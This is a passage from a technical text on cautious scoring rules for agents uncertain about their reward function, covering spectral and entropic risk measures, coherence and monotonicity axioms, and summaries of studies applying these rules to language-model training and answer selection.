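CVaR gives every return in the tail the same weight and ignores the rest. A designer might prefer a weight that is largest for the worst return and falls gradually towards the best. In *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, Acerbi (2001) worked out which such weightings satisfy the four axioms of coherence and named the resulting scores spectral risk measures.

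### A weight for each quantile

Let q(p) be the p-quantile of a policy's return profile, so that q(0.05) is close to the worst return and q(0.95) is close to the best. A spectral risk measure multiplies each quantile by a weight φ(p) and adds up the results:

U(X) = ∫₀¹ φ(p) q(p) dp.

With ten equally likely reward functions, this means sorting the ten returns from worst to best and taking a weighted sum with weights w₁ to w₁₀. Acerbi proves that the score is coherent exactly when φ meets three conditions.

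- The weights are never negative. If one were, a policy could lower its score by earning more, which violates monotonicity.
- The weights add up to one. A policy that earns 4 under every reward function then scores 4, and adding a constant to any profile adds the same constant to its score.
- The weights never rise from worse to better outcomes. Suppose there are two equally likely reward functions, and the profiles (10, 0) and (0, 10) each score 10w₂, where w₂ is the weight on the better return. Their sum is (10, 10), which scores 10. Subadditivity requires 10 to be at least 20w₂, so w₂ can't be more than one half.

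The mean has φ(p) = 1 for all p, and CVaR has φ(p) = 1/α up to α and zero beyond it. Both meet all three conditions. VaR violates the third because it puts all its weight on the quantile at α and none on worse quantiles.

A smoother choice is φ(p) = n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) lists as the dual power spectrum. When n is a whole number, the score is the expected value of the policy's lowest return among n reward functions drawn independently from the reward distribution. In the running example, each extra draw changes the agent's choice.

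| Number of draws, n | Bold | Middling | Steady |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 4 |
| 3 | −2.1 | 3.5 | 4 |

### Every spectral score is a mixture of CVaRs

A curve that never rises can be built from flat blocks that all start at zero and end at different levels. Each block has the shape of a CVaR's weights, so every spectral score is a weighted average of CVaRs. For ten equally likely reward functions, with w₁₁ = 0,

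U(X) = Σ k(wₖ − wₖ₊₁) CVaR at level k/10, summed over k = 1 to 10.

The dual power spectrum with n = 2, for example, gives a weight of 0.02 to the CVaR at 10%, 0.04 to the CVaR at 20%, and so on up to 0.18 at 90%, and the remaining 0.10 to the mean. Mixtures of coherent measures are coherent, and Acerbi uses this to show that the three conditions are sufficient.

BROIL's objective, λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR, is a mixture with only two blocks. At α = 0.2, φ is 5 − 4λ for the worst fifth of the profile and λ for the rest. The scores are then

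- Bold: 6.8λ − 14(1 − λ) = 20.8λ − 14
- Middling: 6.2λ − (1 − λ) = 7.2λ − 1
- Steady: 4.

These formulas give the two switching points from the previous section, 5/7.2 (about 0.69) and 13/13.6 (about 0.96). *Portfolio optimization with spectral measures of risk* (Acerbi and Simonetti, 2002) shows more generally that making the classical trade-off between risk and reward is equivalent to optimising a single spectral measure. A designer who balances the mean against the tail is therefore also choosing a φ.

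The mixture also makes the best policy easier to find. With N equally likely reward functions, the mixture needs at most N CVaRs, and each can enter the linear program from the previous section with its own target and shortfalls. The problem is harder when the risk comes from chance events. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020) searches over functions instead of CVaR's single target, so the outer optimisation is infinite-dimensional. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) also optimises spectral scores in reinforcement learning, but its uncertainty comes from the environment, not the reward function.

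### Six axioms for robots

Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots should use spectral measures, which they call distortion risk metrics. They add two axioms to the four that define coherence.

One is law invariance, introduced earlier. If two tasks have the same distribution of costs, the imaginary certification agency should demand the same deposit for both, even if different outcomes produce the high costs.

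The other axiom is comonotone additivity. Two profiles are comonotone if switching from one reward function to another never raises one profile while lowering the other. For such profiles, the axiom requires U(X + Y) = U(X) + U(Y). Majumdar and Pavone argue that a second robot is no use as a backup if it always does badly when the first one does, so the agency should give no discount for running both. Spectral scores satisfy the axiom because the same ordering of reward functions sorts both profiles from worst to best, so their quantiles add.

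Bold, Middling and Steady are comonotone, since R10 is the worst case for both Bold and Middling, and Steady never varies. Any spectral score of a coin toss between two of them is therefore the average of their separate scores, and no mixture can score higher than the best of the three.

Majumdar and Pavone compare popular measures against the six axioms.

| Risk measure | Axioms it fails |
|---|---|
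| Mean, CVaR, worst case | None |
| VaR | Subadditivity |
| Standard semideviation | Comonotone additivity |
| Entropic risk | Positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |
| Mean–variance | All except translation invariance and law invariance |

The last row corrects the original list, which shows mean–variance as satisfying only law invariance. Mean–variance also satisfies translation invariance, because adding a constant to every cost shifts the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

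They also have doubts about their own list. A humanoid robot might have one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from its target. It can't do one task without the other, so it is unclear what it would mean to compare the risk of the total penalty with the risks of the two penalties added together. They suggest that subadditivity and comonotone additivity may not suit this kind of low-level control, and leave the question open. A similar doubt applies to a return profile if the agent has only one indivisible task.

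Other roboticists have taken up the proposal. Eom and Ersal (2026), in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, use the same six axioms to define risk for vehicles that must avoid obstacles. They set safety margins using a record of how inaccurate earlier predictions of an obstacle's position were, without assuming a particular distribution of errors. An agent that never observes the correct reward function has no such record to calibrate against.

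### What law invariance assumes

Law invariance means it doesn't matter which of two equally likely reward functions a policy fails under. This is reasonable when we can trust both probabilities equally, but often we can't.

Suppose one policy earns 0 under R9 and 10 under the other nine reward functions, while another earns 0 under R10 and 10 under the rest. Every spectral measure ranks them equally. But perhaps the 10% probability of R9 comes from hundreds of demonstrations and could hardly be above 12%, while the 10% probability of R10 comes from a guess in the prior and could be as high as 30%. The lowest mean the first policy could have is then 8.8, compared with 7 for the second. Taking the lowest mean over a set of distributions is coherent, so a designer can prefer the first policy and still keep all four original axioms.

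Acerbi acknowledges that coherent measures which use more than one probability distribution fall outside the spectral class. Fröhlich and Williamson (2022), in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, explain that law invariance relies on one distinguished distribution. Someone using a law-invariant coherent measure can distrust that distribution, but only in the same way everywhere.

Their discussion of the economist Daniel Ellsberg's urns shows what this rules out. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, while another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people don't care which colour they bet on but prefer the first urn. If every bet has a one-half chance of winning, a law-invariant score can't explain the preference, because all four bets have the same distribution of winnings. Fröhlich and Williamson regard the preference as a serious challenge to classical probability, not just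 a mistake. The probabilities in a reward distribution are often more like the second urn's unknown mixture than the first urn's known one.

Law invariance also constrains nothing when no two different return profiles have the same distribution, as with three reward functions that have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The theorem that only mixtures of CVaRs satisfy the six axioms requires either equally likely outcomes or a distribution with no indivisible lumps of probability. A sample of equally weighted reward functions meets this requirement, but a short list with unequal probabilities may not.

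### Who chooses the weights?

The three conditions don't settle the agent's choice, because Bold, Middling and Steady each rank first under some permitted φ. Acerbi accepts this, holding that financial arguments alone can't determine φ and that any curve meeting the conditions represents a legitimate attitude to risk. He adds that CVaR won't satisfy an investor who cares about differences outside the tail, who needs a φ that is positive everywhere.

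Fröhlich and Williamson considered whether combining several risk measures by an objective rule would remove the need to choose one. They found that the legitimate ways of combining them are essentially as varied as the risk measures themselves.

Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the measure from people, by finding one that explains how those people evaluate risk in the given task. They have taken first steps by inferring risk preferences from behaviour, much as inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards. But people may treat the risk of a slippery road differently from the risk that a robot has misunderstood them, so the choices used to learn the measure should include some where the goal itself is uncertain.

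Rank-dependent utility, a theory from economics, offers another way to think about φ. It starts with the worst return and adds each step up to a better one, multiplied by r(P), where P is the probability of doing at least that well. Bold's score is then

−40 + r(0.9) × 52.

Setting r(P) = P gives the mean, and r(P) = Pⁿ gives the dual power spectrum. In general, φ(p) is the slope of r at 1 − p, so φ never rises if r is convex. The full theory also replaces each return with its utility, whereas a spectral measure uses the returns themselves.

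The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a version of this theory as an account of rational choice. On her view, r describes how much an agent cares about the chance of doing better, separately from what it believes and how good it thinks each outcome is. The theory can explain the Allais choices described earlier. If r(P) = P³ and each $1 million is worth 1, the certain million scores 1, while the gamble that might pay $5 million scores 0.974. In the other choice, the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.005 and the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.0013. Most people choose the higher-scoring option in both cases.

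Anyone who accepts the independence axiom will see this as a reason to reject the theory. Those who side with Buchak can use a convex r, but the theory doesn't help them choose one, because it allows rational agents to have different attitudes to risk.

### Policies that win under every φ

Sometimes a designer can compare policies without choosing φ. One policy has first-order stochastic dominance over another if its return is at least as high at every quantile. It then scores at least as high under every spectral measure, because the weights are never negative. Second-order stochastic dominance is a weaker condition, which requires only that the policy's CVaR be at least as high at every level. It guarantees the same result because every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs. Neither relation holds between any two of Bold, Middling and Steady.

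Dominance compares sorted returns, so it depends on law invariance. If R1 and R2 are equally likely, a policy that earns 11 under R1 and 1 under R2 dominates one that earns 0 and 10, even though it does much worse under R2.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses dominance to train language models. One fixed cost model scores every response, so the randomness in cost comes from variation in the prompts and responses. Ordinary Safe RLHF maximises a helpfulness reward while limiting the average cost. The paper's method, RAD, instead compares the new model's cost distribution with a reference model's, quantile by quantile, and requires the weighted sum of the improvements to reach a minimum.

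Chittepu and colleagues describe this as universal control of spectral risk, but the constraint is weaker than dominance because it includes only improvements, not losses. Suppose the reference model's cost is always 0, and the new model's is −20 in 90% of cases and 100 in the other 10%. With equal weights, the improvements add up to 18, which meets the required 10, even though the worst tenth of responses is far worse. Their proof guarantees the full improvement only if no quantile gets worse. They report that such losses typically approach zero by the end of training, but the constraint doesn't enforce this. A guarantee for every φ at once would require full dominance.

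They trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings, using three random seeds for each. The table gives the share of responses that the cost model classified as safe, and the results of a separate test on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts. In that test, GPT-4o-mini compared each model's responses with those of the Safe RLHF model. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Training method | Judged safe | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
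|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| RAD, power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |

Before this training, the reference model gave safe responses 55% of the time, so most of the improvement came from limiting cost at all. Extra weight on the worst responses seems to help a little more. The power and exponential weightings have the clearest advantage on HarmBench, while equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF on either test. Caution also reduced helpfulness in the CVaR, VaR and linear versions, which scored below Safe RLHF on the reward model.

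HarmBench is the better evidence because the same cost model guided the training and scored the first test. Neither test shows what would happen if the cost model were wrong about what is harmful. Applying the idea to uncertain rewards would mean comparing two policies' return profiles over many candidate reward functions.

### Choosing the level after training

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* postpones the choice by training one model that takes α as an input. The random quantity is again the model's output. For each prompt, the method samples several responses, scores them with one reward model (minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy) and maximises the CVaR of those scores. The main experiments used Pythia-70M and added about 1% more parameters to adjust its behaviour to α. Training used α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the tests used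 the values in between.

On a test of harmful responses, the single model's CVaR was 8.54 at α = 0.2 and 9.19 at α = 0.8, where higher is better. Models trained separately for those levels scored 8.58 and 9.21. A model trained only at α = 0.9 scored just 5.57 at 0.2, but one trained only at α = 0.1 scored 9.14 at 0.8, so caution barely lowered the score on this task. It lowered the score more on a task of writing positive film reviews, where the most cautious model scored 0.79 at α = 0.8 and the model trained for that level scored 0.91, although results varied widely between runs.

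Training a model across many levels of α differs from optimising a spectral measure, which scores a single policy with a mixture of CVaRs. The trained model can behave differently at each level, so the user still has to pick an α, and with it a weighting φ that is flat inside the tail and zero outside.

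## The case for exponential weighting: entropic risk

A spectral risk measure weights returns by rank, so the worst of ten returns gets the same weight whether it is −3 or −40. Entropic risk weights returns by size, and the weight grows exponentially as the return falls. For a return profile X, the score is

U(X) = −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)],

where log is the natural logarithm and the positive number θ sets the degree of caution. The logarithm converts the result back into units of reward, so a policy that earns 4 under every reward function scores 4.

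For Bold at θ = 0.1, the expectation is

0.9 × exp(−1.2) + 0.1 × exp(4) ≈ 0.27 + 5.46 = 5.73,

and the score is −10 × log 5.73, or about −17.5. R10 has a probability of only 10%, but it contributes 95% of the total. The table gives the scores at three values of θ.

| θ | Bold | Middling | Steady |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | −17.5 | 5.4 | 4 |
| 1 | −37.7 | −0.7 | 4 |

The agent chooses Bold if θ is below about 0.005, Middling up to about 0.22, and Steady above that.

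### A price for changing the probabilities

CVaR is the lowest mean a policy could have if the probabilities were wrong by a limited factor. Entropic risk has a similar dual form, but with a price instead of a limit. The price depends on the KL divergence, which measures how far some alternative probabilities q are from the agent's own probabilities p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ).

This is zero if q and p are the same and positive otherwise. The dual form is

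U(X) = min over q of { Σ qᵢXᵢ + (1/θ) KL(q‖p) }.

One can picture an adversary who chooses q to make the score as low as possible, but any departure from p adds to the score. The larger θ is, the less a given departure adds.

To prove this, write Z for E[exp(−θX)] and let q*ᵢ = pᵢ exp(−θXᵢ)/Z. These numbers are probabilities, since they are positive and add up to one. Solving for Xᵢ and substituting the result into the adversary's objective gives

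Σ qᵢXᵢ + (1/θ) KL(q‖p) = −(1/θ) log Z + (1/θ) KL(q‖q*).

The first term on the right is the entropic score, which does not depend on q. The second is never negative and is zero only when q = q*. The minimum is therefore the entropic score, and q* achieves it.

For Bold at θ = 0.1, q* raises the probability of R10 from 10% to 95%, whereas CVaR at α = 0.2 would cap it at 50%. Bold's mean under q* is −37.54, and the KL penalty adds back 20.08, for a score of −17.46.

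As θ approaches zero, the price of any departure becomes prohibitive and the score approaches the mean. As θ grows, departures become almost free and the score approaches the worst case. If the worst return is m and has probability p, then

m ≤ U(X) ≤ m + (1/θ) log(1/p),

because the adversary can always put all the probability on the worst reward function. The probability of a disaster therefore matters only through its logarithm once θ is large. If R10 had a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10, Bold's mean would be 11.99 and its CVaR at α = 0.2 would be 11.97. Its entropic score at θ = 1 would still be −30.8, and the agent would still choose Steady.

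### Convex but not coherent

Entropic risk satisfies monotonicity and translation invariance but fails the other two axioms of coherence. It belongs to a wider class, the convex risk measures, which replace those two axioms with a weaker one. For a score, the weaker axiom is

U(tX + (1 − t)Y) ≥ tU(X) + (1 − t)U(Y) for any t between 0 and 1.

A mixture of two profiles must score at least as high as the average of their scores. *Robust risk measures* (2026) notes that adding positive homogeneity makes a convex measure coherent.

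The difference between coherent and convex measures is easiest to see in the dual form. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (Hamel, 2018), a survey, includes a theorem that every convex measure meeting a technical continuity condition is the lowest value, over alternative distributions, of the mean plus a penalty. For a coherent measure, the penalty is zero for every distribution in some set, and all other distributions are excluded. A convex measure can penalize alternatives by different amounts, so that they contribute to the risk "to a different degree" (*Dynamic risk measures*, 2010). For entropic risk, the penalty is the KL divergence, also called relative entropy, which gives the measure its name. *Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives Via Minimization of Risk Measures* (2007) calls entropic risk the most famous convex risk measure.

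Homogeneity fails because multiplying every return by k has the same effect on the agent's choices as multiplying θ by k. At θ = 0.1, Middling scores 5.36. Doubling all its returns raises the score to 8.54, but homogeneity would require 10.73 (twice the unrounded score). The same example also shows that subadditivity fails, since the doubled profile is the sum of two identical ones.

One can defend this failure. Suppose an agent has two tasks, each with Middling's return profile. If the tasks depend on two unrelated reward functions, the total scores 10.73, twice the score of one task, because the expectation of a product of independent terms is the product of their expectations. If both tasks depend on the same reward function, the total scores 8.54. Entropic risk therefore penalizes the total more when one misunderstanding would spoil both tasks. A coherent measure gives the shared case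 exactly twice the score of one task, however many points are at stake.

### Expected utility with an exponential curve

Ranking policies by entropic risk gives the same order as ranking them by the mean of −exp(−θX). The agent is therefore maximising expected utility with the utility function −exp(−θx), and a policy's score is the guaranteed return that the agent values as highly as the policy. *Set risk measures* (2024) describes the entropic measure as the one that exponential utility generates. Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AI systems used the same utility function for wealth.

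The main philosophical attraction of entropic risk is that it satisfies the independence axiom, because it amounts to maximising expected utility over reward functions. In the earlier example, a worst-case rule no longer ranked policy Q above policy P once a third reward function was added under which both earned −5. With equal probabilities and θ = 1, entropic risk ranks Q above P both before and after the addition. The scores afterwards are −3.906 for Q and −3.908 for P. This margin is tiny, but a term that both policies share cannot reverse their order.

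A cautious agent that wants both independence and translation invariance must use entropic risk and can choose only θ. Translation invariance means that adding the same constant c to all returns does not change any preference, so v(x + c) must be a rescaled and shifted copy of the utility function v(x). Only straight lines and exponential curves have this property, and a straight line gives the mean, which is not cautious.

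The agent satisfies independence only for uncertainty about the reward function. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and policy A earns 10 under the first and 0 under the second, while policy B does the reverse. At θ = 0.1 each policy scores 3.8. A coin toss between them earns 5 on average under both reward functions, so it scores 5. If independence also applied to the coin toss, it would have to score 3.8, the same as each policy.

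### When the score is a variance penalty

For small θ, the score is close to the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The full expansion begins

U(X) = μ − θσ²/2 + θ²κ₃/6 − …,

where μ is the mean, σ² is the variance and κ₃ is the average of (X − μ)³. A long tail of low returns makes κ₃ negative and lowers the score further.

If returns are Gaussian, every term after the variance is zero and the formula μ − θσ²/2 is exact. The cleaning robot described earlier could take a shortcut with a mean return of 8 and a standard deviation of 4, or a longer route with a certain return of 5. The shortcut scores 8 − 8θ, so the robot takes the longer route if θ is above 0.375. If the job were twice as long, with both returns and the standard deviation doubled, the robot would switch at θ = 0.1875. VaR and CVaR instead subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, so their switching points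 would stay the same.

The approximation is poor for profiles like Bold's. At θ = 0.1, the first two terms give −5.4, while the true score is −17.5. At θ = 1, they give −114.9, even though Bold never earns less than −40. This suggests that variance penalties can conflict with monotonicity.

The exact score is no harder to optimise than CVaR in principle, because both are concave functions of the occupancy vector. At each step, an optimiser can improve the policy for the average reward function under q*, then recalculate q*. Every reward function keeps some weight and the weights change smoothly, so there is no abrupt cutoff like the one Javed and colleagues blamed for unstable training.

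### Three ways to combine reward models

Developers who train a reward-model ensemble need a rule for turning several rewards into one. Coste and colleagues proposed three in 2024: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple λ of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that a single formula connects them. They replace the reward r for a response with

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

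which is entropic risk with θ = 1/β.

| Rule | When the formula produces it |
|---|---|
| Average reward | β grows without limit (θ approaches 0) |
| Lowest reward | β approaches 0 (θ grows without limit) |
| Average minus λ × variance | Rewards are Gaussian and λ = 1/(2β) = θ/2 |

Taking the lowest reward makes sense if the reward models could be wrong in almost any direction, but it discards the rest of the ensemble's estimates. Hahami and colleagues suggest that this explains earlier experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, in which the lowest reward sometimes worked worse than the average when ensembles were small or their members were too similar.

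Hahami and colleagues also argue that the success of variance penalties suggests that real ensembles are roughly symmetric with a single peak. They acknowledge that tuning λ may compensate for badly estimated variances, and because developers can tune it freely, the inference is weak. The paper reports no training runs, and its one numerical example is an ensemble of ten models in which eight score a response highly and two give it a low score. When β is small, the variance formula gives a reward below the lowest of the ten scores, just as it does for Bold.

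Hahami and colleagues also use β as the strength of the usual KL penalty on the policy, which can make the formula very cautious. With β = 0.1, θ is 10. The ten reward models that Banerjee and colleagues trained had a median variance of 3.81 on ordinary chat prompts, so the Gaussian formula would subtract about 19 points on a scale from 1 to 20. Hahami and colleagues say they equate the two uses of β for simplicity and that a developer could multiply one by a separate constant.

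### An optimistic twin

The same paper derives a second formula, β log E[exp(r/β)], in which uncertainty raises the reward instead of lowering it. At θ = 0.1, it would score Bold at 11.0, Middling at 6.8 and Steady at 4.

In the derivation, O is the event that a response is optimal, and it is assumed to have probability exp(r/β) when the reward is r. Rewards are shifted so that the highest is zero, which keeps this probability at or below one. If r is uncertain, the probability of O is the average, E[exp(r/β)]. By Bayes' rule, learning that O occurred multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by this average. Ordinary training with a KL penalty and a known reward r̃ multiplies that probability by exp(r̃/β), and equating the two factors gives the optimistic formula.

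The signs differ because the two derivations distort the reward distribution in opposite directions. Assuming that a response succeeded is evidence for the reward functions that rate it highly, so their probabilities rise. In the cautious derivation, an adversary raises the probabilities of the reward functions that rate it poorly. The optimistic score has a dual form too:

max over q of { Σ qᵢXᵢ − (1/θ) KL(q‖p) }.

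A helper replaces the adversary and faces the same penalty. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same kind of duality to settings with several learning agents, again with KL divergence as the penalty in the entropic case.

Hahami and colleagues call the optimistic formula the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward, given the assumed probability of O and no concern for robustness. This result depends mostly on the assumed probability. An agent that averages its whole training objective over the reward distribution would use the plain mean, because the objective is linear in the reward. Bayesian reasoning alone therefore favours neither optimism nor caution.

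### Choosing between sixteen answers

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses entropic risk to choose among answers that a language model has already written, so the model needs no retraining. The paper's β is the same as θ, not 1/θ, and its default value is 1.

1. The language model writes 16 candidate answers.
2. A rewriting model produces about eight versions of each answer, changing the wording or formatting but keeping the meaning.
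3. A reward model scores every version. Scores beyond 10 or −10 count as 10 or −10.
4. DARC calculates the entropic score of each answer from these rewards and selects the highest.

A variant, DARC-ε, considers every answer within 0.25 of the best entropic score and picks the one whose rewards vary least.

Zou and colleagues mainly address disagreement between people, which a single average hides. In their human evaluation, five people rated each answer from 0 to 10. The table compares DARC with choosing the highest average reward. "Disputed prompts" are the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement, and "worst 10%" is the mean rating over the 10% of prompts with the lowest ratings.

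| Selection rule | All prompts, mean | All prompts, worst 10% | Disputed prompts, mean | Disputed prompts, worst 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest average | 7.56 | 6.73 | 7.62 | 6.10 |
| DARC | 7.84 | 7.36 | 8.18 | 7.43 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 7.62 | 8.34 | 7.60 |

Caution didn't lower the average rating here, and one of the paper's examples suggests why. On the question of whether a US firearms agency violates people's rights, the answer with the highest average reward argued one side and got ratings from 1 to 9. DARC-ε chose a calmer legal explanation, which got ratings from 6 to 8 and a higher average.

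The evidence for exponential weighting in particular is weaker. Two other selection methods had mean ratings of 7.82 and 7.83, almost the same as plain DARC, so most of DARC-ε's lead over them comes from its tie-break. The size of the gain is also unclear. In the main results, DARC-ε scores 0.52 points higher than selecting by highest average, but in a robustness check on what the paper describes as the same human ratings, it scores only 0.13 higher.

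Zou and colleagues also compared the entropic score with CVaR, using Qwen2.5-14B to write the answers and a reward model to judge them. DARC had a mean reward of 5.92 and CVaR 5.73. On the worst 10% of prompts, they averaged 5.38 and 5.16 respectively. But this is a weak test of CVaR, because with about nine rewards per answer, CVaR at the paper's usual 10% level is the lowest reward, whereas the entropic score uses all of them.

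### Rewording as a substitute for disagreement

Developers can rarely collect several human ratings for every candidate answer, so DARC uses the variation across rewrites as a proxy for disagreement between raters. The proxy has some value. Its rank correlation with actual disagreement was 0.65, falling to 0.41 after Zou and colleagues controlled for average reward and length. Of the 100 prompts with the most variation across rewrites, 64 were also among the 100 on which people disagreed most, compared with the 20 expected by chance.

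The proxy can also fail badly in individual cases. One prompt asked what position a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. All the raters gave the correct answer the same score, but the reward model's scores for its rewrites had a standard deviation of 3.2. Another answer, to a probability question, stopped before giving the final number. Raters disagreed on its score, but rewording it did not change its reward. Zou and colleagues describe the proxy as a way to screen for disagreement, not as a measure of how much there is.

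One reward model scores all the rewrites, which is the bigger limitation when rewards are uncertain. If the model overrates flattery, it will probably overrate every flattering version, and the entropic score will show no risk. Zou and colleagues replaced half of the rewrites with versions that removed flattery, excess length and rigid formatting. On prompts chosen to expose such biases, the correlation with human disagreement rose from 0.46 to 0.57.

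Another version of DARC comes closer to a return profile by using three reward models. It calculates an entropic score for each model's rewards, then combines the three scores with a second entropic formula that has its own degree of caution. The first formula accounts for variation in wording, and the second for uncertainty about which reward model to trust. This version did better than choosing the answer with the highest average reward on 278 of 500 prompts and worse on 49, but the same three reward models chose and judged the answers.

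### What does θ = 0.1 mean?

The exponent θX must be a pure number, so θ has units of one over reward. If a developer multiplies all rewards by four, the mean, VaR and CVaR rank policies exactly as before. But an agent with θ fixed at 0.1 switches from Middling to Steady, as if its θ had become 0.4, even though the task is the same. Zou and colleagues recommend exponential utility partly because human comparisons often determine rewards only up to a shift and a change of scale. With θ fixed, however, a shift leaves its rankings unchanged but a change of scale can alter them.

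A designer can choose θ sensibly if the unit of reward has a clear meaning. One way is to decide how much lower a return must be before it should count ten times as heavily at the same probability, then set θ to log 10 divided by that gap. A gap of about 23 points gives θ = 0.1. In the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point gap means that a person prefers the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, which gives the unit some meaning for language models.

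Another option is to cap the adversary's divergence from p instead of penalizing it. The score is then the lowest mean over all distributions whose KL divergence from p is at most log(1/α). This is the entropic value-at-risk, a coherent risk measure that Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012 and that *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) cites. It does not depend on the unit of reward, but it violates the independence axiom. It is also at least as cautious as CVaR at the same α, since every distribution allowed under CVaR is also within the cap. At α = 0.2, Bold scores about −33, compared with −14 under CVaR.

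### When the score is minus infinity

Exponential weights can grow faster than the probabilities of extreme losses shrink. Suppose a policy's loss follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. Its entropic score is

(1/θ) log(1 − 10θ),

which is −13.9 at θ = 0.05 and −25.6 at θ = 0.09. At θ = 0.1 and above it is minus infinity. CVaR at α = 0.2 is −26.1. If the probability of a loss shrinks only as a power of its size, the entropic score is minus infinity for every positive θ. An agent whose policies all have such tails can't rank them at all, even if their means are finite and very different.

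A finite sample of reward functions hides this problem because the calculated score is always finite, but the lowest draw can dominate that score. With 2,000 equally weighted draws and θ = 1, the score is at most 7.6 points above the lowest return in the sample, so two samples from the same distribution can give very different scores. Hahami and colleagues suggest using CVaR when rewards have heavy tails.

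DARC avoids infinite scores by treating any reward below −10 as −10. Zou and colleagues say this cutoff rarely matters in practice, and it is reasonable if rewards below −10 are mostly errors in the reward model. But if such a reward signals a real catastrophe, the cutoff removes the information that exponential weighting was supposed to use, because a reward of −10 million counts the same as −10.

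## Must a cautious score respect unanimity among the reward functions?

At θ = 1, the variance approximation to entropic risk scores Bold far below its worst return of −40, so a policy that returned exactly −40 under every reward function would rank above Bold. This violates monotonicity, which for return profiles is the unanimity rule that a policy must not score lower than another if it does at least as well under every candidate reward function.

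Monotonicity is the hardest of the four axioms to give up. A cautious agent normally accepts a lower return under some reward functions to protect itself under others. An agent that breaks monotonicity gives up return without gaining any protection, because the policy it rejects does at least as well under every candidate reward function. The axiom also assumes little, since it compares returns only within each reward function and ignores the probabilities. Errors in the reward distribution therefore cannot undermine it. Majumdar and Pavone have doubts about subadditivity for some robots, but they think monotonicity should arguably hold for all of them.

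### How a penalty punishes good news

Suppose a cleaning robot's policy P is to follow its usual route, which earns 1 under every candidate reward function. Policy Q follows the same route and also waters the plants. Watering adds 4 under half of the reward functions and nothing under the rest, so Q earns 5 or 1 with equal probability.

Q has a mean of 3, a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Mean minus variance scores Q at 3 − 4 = −1 and P at 1, so the robot leaves the plants dry. It would even prefer a policy that earns 0 under every reward function to Q, which never earns less than 1. Subtracting k standard deviations from the mean scores Q at 3 − 2k, which is below P's score when k exceeds 1.

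To see where the problem comes from, raise one return Xᵢ, which has probability pᵢ, by a small amount ε. The mean μ rises by pᵢε and the variance changes by 2pᵢ(Xᵢ − μ)ε. The score μ − λσ² therefore changes by

pᵢ[1 − 2λ(Xᵢ − μ)]ε.

This is negative if Xᵢ is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the same limit for investments. Beyond it, an optimiser can raise the score by lowering the policy's return under the reward functions that rate it highest. For Q with λ = 1, the weights are 2.5 on the return of 1 and −1.5 on the return of 5. Lowering λ raises the limit, but no positive λ removes it.

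A score that subtracts k standard deviations from the mean return can violate unanimity, because raising a return that is already more than σ/k above the mean lowers the score. With N equally likely reward functions, no return can be more than √(N − 1) standard deviations above the mean, so the score respects unanimity if k is at most 1/√(N − 1), which is one third for ten reward functions. The multipliers that reproduce VaR and CVaR at 5% for Gaussian returns are much larger, at 1.645 and 2.06.

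Dividing the mean by the standard deviation causes a similar problem, because improving an outcome can lower the ratio. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2025) considers an investment that returns −0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 with equal probability, which has a ratio of 0.81. Doubling the best outcome to 2.4 lowers the ratio to 0.80. Giving away 0.9 of that 2.4 would raise it to 0.82.

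In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one robot controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 under four equally likely disturbances, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same disturbances. Mean plus variance, the equivalent rule for costs, scores the first controller 3.75 and the second 3.44. The robot therefore picks the second controller, even though it costs more under one disturbance and the same under the others.

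### Scores that respect unanimity

The other candidates all satisfy the axiom. The mean, CVaR and spectral scores satisfy it because they never give a quantile a negative weight. If Q earns at least as much as P under every reward function, it is at least as likely to reach any target, so its VaR is no lower than P's. Entropic risk satisfies the axiom because exp(−θX) falls whenever X rises.

| Score | P | Q |
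|---|---:|---:|
| Mean | 1 | 3 |
| VaR, α = 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Spectral (dual power, n = 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Entropic, θ = 1 | 1 | 1.68 |
| Mean − variance | 1 | −1 |
| Mean − 1.645 standard deviations | 1 | −0.29 |

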